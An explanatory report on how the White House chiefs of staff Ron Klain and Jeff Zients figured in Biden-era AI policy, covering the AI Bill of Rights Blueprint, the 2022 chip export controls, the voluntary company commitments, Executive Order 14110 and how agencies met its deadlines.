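# Ron Klain, Jeff Zients and the White House chief of staff's office in Biden's AI policy

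## The chief of staff's office and AI policy under Ron Klain, 2021 to February 2023

Ron Klain was President Joe Biden's chief of staff from January 2021 to February 2023, and Jeff Zients held the post from then until Biden left office in January 2025. The chief of staff, the president's most senior aide, runs the White House staff and controls what reaches the president and when. Over those four years, the administration published a set of principles for automated systems, cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips and obtained voluntary safety pledges from the leading AI companies. In October 2023 it also issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many AI tasks with deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

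Published accounts differ over how much of this Zients's office drove. Hardly any discuss Klain's role, and most of the available information about AI policy during his two years as chief of staff concerns other people.

### What a chief of staff can do to a policy

No law requires a president to have a chief of staff. The job's power comes from closeness to the president. Al Jazeera's *Biden names Jeff Zients as new White House chief of staff* describes chiefs of staff as gatekeepers who also manage the staff and oversee how policy is carried out.

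The chief of staff can influence policy on a subject like AI in several ways. He can raise or lower its place among senior aides' daily priorities. He can make one official responsible for it, which matters a good deal when half a dozen offices each handle a part. If two departments disagree over a draft, he can settle the dispute or take it to the president; otherwise, the draft can sit for months. He can also decide whether the subject goes on the president's calendar.

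An aide from the science office of Trump's second White House told the newsletter Statecraft that a chief of staff's "event horizon is like 10 days". The aide was describing a different White House, but Klain seems to have worked to a similar rhythm. In his farewell speech, transcribed in Rev's *Ron Klain’s Full Speech as He Steps Down* (2023), he recalled that the senior staff had started every day for two years with a Zoom call at 8:20. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement on Departure of Ron Klain* that the two of them usually spoke several times a day. Klain made his name in the job through his work with Congress. The Daily Star's *Biden names new White House chief of staff* credits him with the bargaining that got a series of large bills through Congress with a very narrow Democratic majority.

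Bruce Reed, one of Klain's deputies, was responsible for technology policy. Reed had been Biden's chief of staff in the vice president's office, and had later helped to write California's 2018 privacy law while advising Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns against the effects of social media on children. In Politico's 2023 profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Tim Wu, who had just arrived to oversee competition policy in early 2021, recalled Reed taking out a card, writing "TECH POLICY" at the top and listing the problems he wanted to work on. The list included platform accountability, antitrust and net neutrality, with AI last.

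Two other parts of the White House did the detailed work. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and has no regulatory power, handled AI and civil rights. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led it for part of 2022, reported to Reed. The National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, handled AI and China under the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*, Sullivan set up a new directorate in mid-2021 for advanced chips, quantum computing and similar technologies.

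### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022 OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page document on how governments and companies should build and use automated systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* for the release lists five protections. Systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should not abuse people's data. People should know when an automated system is in use and why it produced its result, and should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix a mistake. If a bank's software rejected a loan application, for example, the applicant would learn that software was involved and why it rejected the application, and could ask an employee to review the decision.

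In *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the blueprint for OSTP. Nelson gets most of the credit. According to the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, she led the drafting, the public and interagency review, and the adoption. That is a press statement from her later employer, but Politico's account does not contradict it. In that account, Nelson worked on the text "under Reed's guidance" and learned that success in Reed's office meant using plain language. The fact sheet quotes Nelson and Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser, but does not mention Klain or Reed.

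The draft then spent months in clearance, where other offices review a text and raise objections. Politico describes the release as coming "after much delay". The published text was cautious. By its own terms, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* (November 2022), Alex Engler complained that an opening disclaimer made the non-binding principles especially non-binding for law enforcement. *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022), a note for human-resources executives, interpreted the word "blueprint" as a retreat from what the White House had first called for.

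Engler dismissed the criticism that the document was toothless. He argued that an OSTP paper could never be binding, because binding rules have to come from agencies with legal authority over hiring, credit, housing or medicine, and several of those agencies were already at work. His own objection was that nobody at the centre was pushing the slow ones. A Trump order of December 2020 had told civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, but the official guidance required only the department, the system's name and a description, and almost every department gave only those. The Office of Management and Budget had separately asked agencies how their existing legal powers applied to AI. Many never replied, and only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a response Engler considered meaningful. He wanted the White House to share what agencies learned, find their common obstacles and put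 political pressure on slow agencies.

A chief of staff's office can do this kind of work, but OSTP mostly cannot. Engler criticized the White House as a whole and did not name Klain. His criticism is still the best contemporary evidence that in 2022 someone was writing AI regulation but no one was there to enforce it.

Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, also conclude that the Blueprint had minimal impact on the government's approach in its first year. They searched the public records of the fifteen federal departments, starting a year after the release. Five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done something in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or responded to older executive orders, which agencies have to obey. The method could easily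 miss influence, as the researchers acknowledge, because officials who borrow an idea from an advisory paper have no reason to cite it. The administration did plan to check AI models against the Blueprint's principles, among other standards, in a public test at the DEF CON hacker conference, which it announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) of 4 May.

### The chip export controls of 7 October 2022

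Three days after the Blueprint, the Commerce Department announced binding rules that stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains how the rules worked together. They covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted data-centre chips, thousands of which train a large model together, and excluded game consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence but could expect a refusal. Chinese firms would otherwise have designed replacements, so the rules also barred factories anywhere in the world that relied on American tools or software from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. Further rules restricted the machines China would need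 to make advanced chips at home and the American components it would need to build those machines.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a 2025 account based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, traces the idea behind this policy to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Jason Matheny was its founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan worked there. In 2020 Chhabra co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate their exports of leading AI chips to China, and Khan co-wrote one on chipmaking equipment. All four men then went to work on AI policy in Biden's White House. In the spring of 2022 Chhabra and Matheny took Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at Commerce, to breakfast and told him they were planning something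 big.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from three administrations, gives much the same account and adds Biden's role. Officials had instructions to start on the equipment controls as early as the transition. Sullivan backed the plan, and Biden had signed off by early 2022. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow ("use a scalpel") but to "go for the jugular" in the broader competition with China.

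Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items while Commerce wanted a more tailored list, and that he and Chhabra "argued all the time". Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra brought Commerce, Defense, Energy and State into line. The policy had an official in charge of it, Sullivan's backing and a president who had made up his mind. Neither account mentions Klain or suggests that the policy needed the chief of staff to intervene.

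Whether the controls worked is still disputed. Nvidia designed new chips that fell just within the limits, and Commerce had to ban those in October 2023. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said that China still could not make comparable chips, but conceded that any such barrier weakens over time. By then the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip well above the limits Estevez and his colleagues had set.

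### Klain's own part

Klain already knew technology companies when he came to the White House from Revolution, the venture capital firm of AOL founder Steve Case (Mascarenhas, 2020, *President-elect Joseph Biden plucks Revolution’s Ron Klain as new chief of staff*). But the public record does not show that he shaped the Blueprint or the chip controls, and no statement by him on AI from those years has been found.

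Klain's farewell speech on 1 February 2023 is the closest thing to a personal account of what he thought the two years had been about. He listed the economic plan, infrastructure, judges, health care, gun control, climate, student debt and a marijuana pardon, but not AI or the export controls. Biden's tribute at the same event doesn't mention AI either, in the transcript the White House (2023) published.

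That omission is weak evidence, because Klain also left out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that paid for new semiconductor factories, and nobody would conclude that his White House had ignored it. Farewells tend to feature the achievements that audiences will applaud. The two reports on the chip controls are also slanted, since officials who worked on a policy tend to center its story on themselves and their colleagues. A measure that reached the president may well have gone through the chief of staff first, but that is a guess from the job description, and nothing published so far supports it. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the chief of staff's office contributed to the Blueprint through Reed.

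### The complaint about the years before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about ten weeks before Klain left. In June 2023, Diamond's CNN report *From ChatGPT to executive orders* described how the White House had changed since the release. Several people who had advised it on AI told Diamond that the Blueprint was an important foundation, but that they had worried the administration was not giving AI enough attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, said their answers would have been very different six months earlier.

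Officials replied that they were not starting from scratch, pointing to the Blueprint and to the risk management framework that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January 2023. They could also have cited the chip controls, which came before ChatGPT. Several officials had taken a large risk on those controls because they thought AI was near a turning point.

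The complaint seems right about domestic policy but wrong about China. Reed's card, the months of clearance and the unanswered requests to agencies all suggest that people in the White House took AI seriously but didn't treat it as urgent. The critics were mostly anonymous and spoke after ChatGPT had made their subject fashionable, but Engler had made much the same point in print nine days before ChatGPT's release. On chips, by contrast, the White House acted before most of the public had heard of large language models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked at OSTP until the summer of 2022, gave Diamond a kinder explanation for the change of pace, which was that ChatGPT spread to everyone a fear that specialists already had. None of the people Diamond quoted blamed Klain by name.

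### The handover and the equity order

Biden announced on 27 January 2023 that Zients would replace Klain as chief of staff, and held a ceremony for both men on 1 February. Zients took over on 8 February, the day after the State of the Union address, as The Daily Star had reported in advance. The Hill's *White House bids farewell to Klain* (2023) dated the start of his tenure to the ceremony, which has caused some confusion.

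Biden signed Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, on 16 February, eight days into Zients's tenure. It built on an equity order from Biden's first day in office and, according to Diamond, directed agencies to root out bias in the AI they used and to combat algorithmic discrimination. Unlike the Blueprint, it was binding on agencies. Eight days is very little time to write an executive order and get it through the departments, so the drafting probably began under Klain, but Diamond does not connect the order with either man.

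## Jeff Zients's case for speed, the voluntary commitments and the executive order

Zients had built his reputation in government by repairing programmes that had gone wrong. Serino (2023), in *Who is Jeff Zients, Biden's next chief of staff?*, lists the main ones. In 2009 he dealt with the backlog in "Cash for Clunkers", a scheme that paid drivers to replace old cars. In 2013 he led the repair of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at launch. He also served as acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and ran the COVID-19 response under Biden. Andy Slavitt, who worked with him on the website and the pandemic, told Serino that Zients cared about "the unsexy stuff of getting decisions made in government". During the website repair they sometimes spoke every two hours, including at night.

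He was also rich and close to business. He had been a top executive at the Advisory Board Company, a Washington consulting firm, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden picks Jeff Zients as his next White House chief of staff* (2023) put his wealth at between $90 million and $400 million. According to Michigan Public (2023), he had run an investment fund and sat on Facebook's board. Jeff Hauser, who runs the progressive Revolving Door Project, objected to that background. Peter Loge, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, told Serino that such criticism missed the point, because a chief of staff doesn't set policy but is there "to make the machine work". On AI, though, the speed of the White House's work was part of the policy, and Zients defended that speed in three interviews in 2023.

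### The argument for speed

Zients's argument began with social media. In July 2023 he told Axios that one lesson from that period was "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology" (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*). Biden held the same view. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he believed the government had been late to address the risks of social media and that young Americans were now living with the effects on their mental health.

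Zients told Diamond in June that officials could not take years to understand or regulate AI: "You've got to measure time in weeks." He argued that even good rules would fail if they came too slowly, because the technology would already have "leapfrogged" the government's action.

The government also didn't need to wait for Congress, since it could use powers it already had. Diamond reported that officials were listing existing regulations that could apply to AI and looking for gaps. OMB was preparing rules on how agencies buy and use AI, which would use the government's purchasing power to support its standards.

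Zients did not think these powers were enough. He told Axios that the government would need legislation to hire experts, to gain authority over private companies and to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

The best-known line of the campaign for speed, "We can't move at a normal government pace", came from Biden, as Zients recalled in an October interview with the Associated Press. Zients said Biden also told his staff that they must move "as fast, if not faster than the technology itself".

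The social media lesson supports a weaker conclusion than the one Zients drew. The failure there was years of inaction, and even a rule that took twelve months to write would have been a great improvement. That is a reason to start early, but it hardly shows that one month of work is better than six. The point about leapfrogging does apply to delays of months, but the next generation of models can make hasty rules obsolete just as easily. Executive action handles that problem better than a statute because a president can amend it quickly. But a successor can cancel it just as quickly, so the plan depended heavily on Congress.

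### From the May meeting to the pledges

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including Zients and Reed, met the heads of four AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in. The White House readout lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and their security against attackers. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, officials also told the companies to come back within a month with ideas for rules to govern them. The readout mentions the chief executives' promise to keep talking, but no deadline.

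Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. The work went quickly, partly because the companies were helping to write their own terms. Biden met eight academics and advocates in San Francisco on 20 June, when the companies had already been considering the White House's question for more than six weeks. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July.

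Senior White House officials had been meeting on AI two or three times a week since the spring, and Biden's closest advisers often discussed it at their Saturday strategy sessions. Boak (2023) reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* that Zients's office was developing a set of actions for the coming weeks. An official told The Hill that Zients "is overseeing a process to rapidly develop decisive actions", and the White House repeated the quote in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), its roundup of the day's coverage. Much of what reporters wrote about his role that week came from the White House, which had an interest in appearing active.

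By autumn the group was meeting three times a week in the Roosevelt Room, with Reed as chair. Sullivan, OSTP director Prabhakar, Lael Brainard of the National Economic Council and congressional liaison Shuwanza Goff attended regularly, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo sometimes joined them. National security officials worried about what Russia and China might do with AI, while economic officials feared that conflicting national rules would stifle American companies. A group this senior could take up such a disagreement within days, whereas the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had spent months in clearance in 2022.

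Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their pledges on 21 July, eleven weeks after the May meeting. On 12 September Zients and Raimondo hosted a second group at the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

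### What the companies promised

The text of the July pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to biological and cyber risks, self-copying and bias;
- work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments;
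- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how the companies tested them;
- put a priority on research into bias, privacy and other risks to society;
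- support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything on the market, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the existing frontier. The companies therefore did not have to publish new safety reports on the chatbots people were using that summer. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Without that change, a company that trailed the leaders might never have built a model the pledges covered.

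The voluntary commitments did not require anyone to check whether the companies complied. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Biden nonetheless called them "real" and "concrete", in remarks reported in Transport Topics' *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards*. In the Axios interview, Zients focused more on execution, asking "How rigorous are your security protocols?" and, about watermarking, "How fast does that happen?"

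### Did the companies keep the pledges?

Some critics called the pledges toothless. Administration officials replied, according to Politico's profile of Reed, that this was what was possible in a month. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but it explains less about what followed. About two and a half months passed between the May meeting and the announcement, and the second round in September still included no way to check on the companies, although a senior official had promised Diamond in June "appropriate methods to ensure companies live up to these commitments".

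*Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree…* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted on the day of the pledges that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media and Reed's former employer, said in the report that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

David Evan Harris (2024) objected in Senate testimony that when one company restrains itself, a less responsible one fills the gap. He recalled that in 2018 Facebook chose to show people fewer viral videos, and TikTok took the audience. Harris called the White House pledges "positive steps. But not enough." He drew on the same history as Zients but concluded that restraint has to bind every company, however quickly the first few sign.

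A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, AI policy specialist Merve Hickok said she saw some good practices in the companies' own products but little progress on governance or protecting rights.

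Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later carried out the fullest test of the commitments, scoring all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

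The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

Scores varied even more between pledges. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but automatic passes for those that made no audio or image models raised that figure. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. On red-teaming, companies averaged only 35%, and just OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

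Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of any pledge, whether one uses the 17% in Wang and colleagues' abstract or the 22.9% in their results. The gap between the two figures exactly matches the effect of a discrepancy in Palantir's score, which is zero in the text but full marks in the results table.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, not that the company had broken it. Apart from the pledge on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. Nor can the study show whether a company with a high score changed its behaviour after signing or would have done the same anyway. The leading companies already had large safety programmes to write about. The scores therefore measure disclosure better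 than compliance, and they cannot settle whether the pledges made AI safer.

The 2023 voluntary commitments were weakly drafted. The companies promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what would count, and the White House asked much the same of chip designers, software sellers and model developers. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, different duties for different kinds of company and regular public reports. The White House took some of this approach in its 2024 commitments on sexual abuse imagery, where Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations, so better voluntary pledges were possible. Haste probably explains some of the vagueness in 2023, though companies negotiating their own terms also had little reason to ask for precision.

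### Executive Order 14110

On 26 October 2023 Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to review the final order. Boak and O'Brien report that the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker. Biden signed the order on 30 October, just under six months after the meeting with the chief executives.

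The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out eight principles, covering safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Most of the text gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could help someone create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Commerce Department was to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

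The order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It defined these "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to block such uses.

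In July the companies had agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and by the end of October the government was requiring some of it. This is the best evidence that the pledges were an interim step toward binding rules. But "every lever" had limits, because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and Biden could not give them the same instructions as his own departments.

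Early reactions to the order were warm. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, reported one verdict that this was "the first time where the government is ahead of things". The order ran to 111 pages and pleased both the industry and its critics, but Politico's reporters, in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), suspected that its length was a way to "paper over" the quarrel between rival camps on AI.

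### Present harms and the charge of panic

One of those camps feared that the rush to deal with chatbots would draw attention away from the harms older systems were already causing, such as bias in software that screens job applicants or tenants. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit with ties to the industry, told Politico late that summer that she and her allies were working to keep the White House focused on such problems. The American Civil Liberties Union also pressed its concerns in meetings at the White House.

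The order won some of them over. Givens said she was "thrilled", and pointed to measures such as asking the housing secretary to look into AI screening that might break housing law. Reed maintained that the White House did not have to choose between present and future dangers: "My job is to lose sleep over both." The use of AI by police and border agencies remained contentious. Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP official, told the Associated Press that it was among the hardest problems inside the government, and mentioned facial recognition, which performs unevenly across racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests.

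Robert Atkinson criticized the White House for moving too fast. He ran the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an industry-friendly think tank, and had worked with Reed in the 1990s. "We're in a tech panic cycle," he told Politico, and the White House should have been "the voice of reason and caution" instead of joining in. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who had briefed Reed that spring, argued that AI was learning so fast that the government had to act before anyone knew exactly what it would do.

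Atkinson and Tristan Harris disagreed about whether it is worse to regulate too early, which may burden useful products because of dangers that never appear, or to wait for proof. By the time there is proof, the companies may be too powerful to regulate, as Reed and Biden believed had happened with social media. Atkinson's charge fits the administration's language better than its actions. The order mostly directed agencies to study, test and write guidance, and it mainly required AI developers to provide information. These were modest steps that a later government could easily drop if the fears proved wrong.

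The measures were just as easy to drop if the fears proved right. Zients had wanted Congress to make them last, but this last part of his case failed. A year after the order, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that federal AI regulation had changed little and that comprehensive privacy legislation, which Biden had sought alongside the order, had not won enough support. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union had already spent more than two years on its AI rules when Biden signed the order and was still finishing them, but it later enacted them as law.

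## Deadlines and agency coordination after the order was signed

Executive Order 14110 assigned each task to an official or agency, often listed other offices to consult, and usually set a deadline in days from 30 October 2023. *By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 150 requirements divided among more than 50 federal bodies. About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, of which 94% fell within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days.

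Safety and security came first. In that part of the order 90% of the requirements had dates, compared with 64% for civil rights and half for workers and for privacy. Many of the undated tasks were continuing duties, which don't suit a deadline, so the gap is not simply a ranking of what the White House cared about. Still, the advocates who had pressed for attention to present harms won many provisions and rather fewer dates. That mattered, because in earlier federal AI orders the Stanford researchers had been able to confirm dated tasks at a considerably higher rate than undated ones. (Dated tasks also tend to be more concrete, so they are easier to confirm.)

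Two explanations have been offered for the short deadlines. Much of the work may already have been under way, or the White House may have wanted to finish before a new president could revoke the order.

### The White House AI Council

The order created the White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies and see that they acted on time. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it. The order lists 28 other members, including most of the cabinet and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list includes the vice president's chief of staff but not the president's.

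The order did not change any department's legal authority, so Reed could not overrule a cabinet secretary, but he could ask one in front of the others why a task was late. Alex Engler had called for roughly this kind of pressure in 2022, when agencies were ignoring requests about AI.

The clearest documentary link between Zients's office and the deadlines is a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) describes the Office of the White House Chief of Staff as responsible for coordinating the order's implementation. But it attributes particular actions to the deputy chief of staff, who set up the Council and, on 17 November 2023, convened a task force on hiring AI specialists. The task force met weekly until February 2024 and monthly after that. Officials told the auditors that the Council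 met every four to six weeks.

Reed also convened the Council on 29 January 2024, the day after the first big batch of deadlines. The public record has no comparable account of Zients chairing a meeting on the order, pressing a late department to finish its work or settling a dispute over a task. He may have done these things, but the documents show only that the work went through his office.

### Reports from AI developers

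The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. Official guidance on these tests wasn't due until July, so before then companies would report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of models to influence events.

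Commerce was supposed to decide which models were powerful enough to require reporting. Until it did, the order set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them, so the government would know who could train such a model before anyone had done it. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about twelve days, though it would take longer in practice.

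On 26 January, two days before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department was using the act to survey the companies. Three days later the White House counted the task as complete. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" in its public tracker. Commerce had not said which companies had to comply, and the duty to collect and assess reports would continue. Stanford HAI also noted resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

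In October 2024 the White House said companies had told the Commerce Department about their test results, training plans and computing clusters. It did not name the companies or describe what officials did with the information. Some of that secrecy was reasonable, since the reports covered security measures and dangerous capabilities, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the reports affected any decisions.

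More than ten months after Biden signed the order, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The order had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", and a regular reporting requirement would have served that purpose better than a survey. But Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Days later Axios reported that the requirement to share safety results "is now gone".

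Commerce met the deadline with the quickest tool available but left too little time to finalize a more durable rule. The new administration could still have repealed a final rule, but only through another round of rulemaking. The order's main binding duty on AI developers lasted about a year.

### Rules for the government's own AI

OMB had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their own use of AI. It issued the policy, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the day it was due.

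The order had specified much of the content of M-24-10. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer, and large agencies would also set up boards of senior officials to oversee AI. Systems that could affect people's rights or safety would need minimum safeguards. The order's list of safeguards repeated several protections from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as notice and human review, and also included public consultation, data quality checks and continuous monitoring. Agencies had been free to ignore the Blueprint, but M-24-10 made such safeguards mandatory.

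OMB's AI policy is the best argument for the order's deadlines. In December 2023, GAO reported that OMB still had not produced the guidance on buying and using AI that earlier federal requirements called for. Without it, agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow that guidance. The order gave OMB a deadline, and OMB published the policy less than four months after GAO's report.

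The memorandum gave agencies until 27 May to name their chief AI officers and set up the boards. In October OMB issued a second policy, M-24-18, on buying AI from companies. A Stanford review from January 2025, summarized on Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, found that the White House and agencies had taken "significant steps" to organize their leadership on AI, but that consistent compliance across agencies still depended on senior officials pushing for it.

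### Did agencies meet the deadlines?

In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had reported completing all the 90-day actions. It made a similar claim six months after the order was signed, and at one year it said that agencies had completed every action due so far on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". The total is believable because Stanford's percentages imply about 101 requirements due in the first year.

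It is hard to confirm that agencies finished every requirement the White House called complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for public evidence, beyond the White House's own fact sheet, on the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete. It accepted agency announcements, official documents or independent reporting. It confirmed 11 as fully implemented, judged eight to be in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. At 180 days it could confirm 49 of 69, or 71%.

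Agencies had not necessarily missed the rest, because "in progress" included tasks they had begun properly but that required continuing action. The State Department, for example, had launched a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States, as the order asked, but it also had to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts, so the researchers did not mark the task as finished. Other gaps came from secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and the researchers accepted that doing so could help an attacker.

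Some gaps in the reporting had no such excuse. The White House said in its fact sheet that the Department of Transportation had created an AI working group and asked several advisory bodies for help, but the researchers found nothing specific about either claim elsewhere. They still considered the reporting a great improvement on that for earlier AI orders.

GAO had better access because it could ask agencies for documents and interview officials. It found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. "Rarely for GAO, we had no recommendations," Kevin Walsh, who directs its information technology work, said in remarks reported by MeriTalk. But GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, all of which concerned management, hiring and coordination, and none of which came from the safety section.

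GAO also checked whether agencies had done the work by June 2024, not whether they had done it on time. One of its 13 requirements was a framework for speeding up security approval of AI tools for government use. The General Services Administration had to issue it by the end of January 2024, and the White House counted all of the 90-day tasks as complete that month. According to GAO, the agency finalized and issued the framework on 27 June. The White House may have been counting a draft. If so, it reported the task complete before the framework was final, and it could have done the same with others among the hundred.

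Nobody seems to have checked the one-year claim in the same detail. Stanford last updated its assessments in June 2024, four months before the White House made that claim.

### Speed and quality

Agencies probably met most of the deadlines, if completion is counted generously, but that is fairly weak evidence of the quality of their work. At the 90-day mark, Axios pointed out that the public still knew little about the substance of what agencies were producing.

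Agencies could easily finish many of the tasks without changing anything outside the government. Commerce had 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained powerful models. It proposed them, and the White House could truthfully call the task done. But cloud companies did not have to report anything until Commerce adopted a final rule, and the order set no deadline for that.

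Workload was also a problem. Ben Buchanan, by then a White House adviser on AI, told Axios in spring 2024 that agency staff were carrying out the order on top of their existing jobs: "We didn't take things off their plate." He defended this by saying that AI was changing those jobs anyway. That may be true, but adding work this way can also lead agencies to meet deadlines with thin reports.

The order contained more requirements on hiring than on any other subject, 21 by Stanford's count. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists after six months and more than 250 after a year. Most of the deadlines had passed by then, so agencies did much of the technical work while still recruiting people qualified to do it.

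The deadlines were still reasonable. OMB's guidance was already overdue when the order set a date for it, and a slower schedule would have left more work unfinished when Biden's term ended. The deadlines got agencies to produce documents, but finding out whether those documents made federal AI safer or fairer would have taken years, longer than the order lasted.

### Zients, data centres and the final weeks

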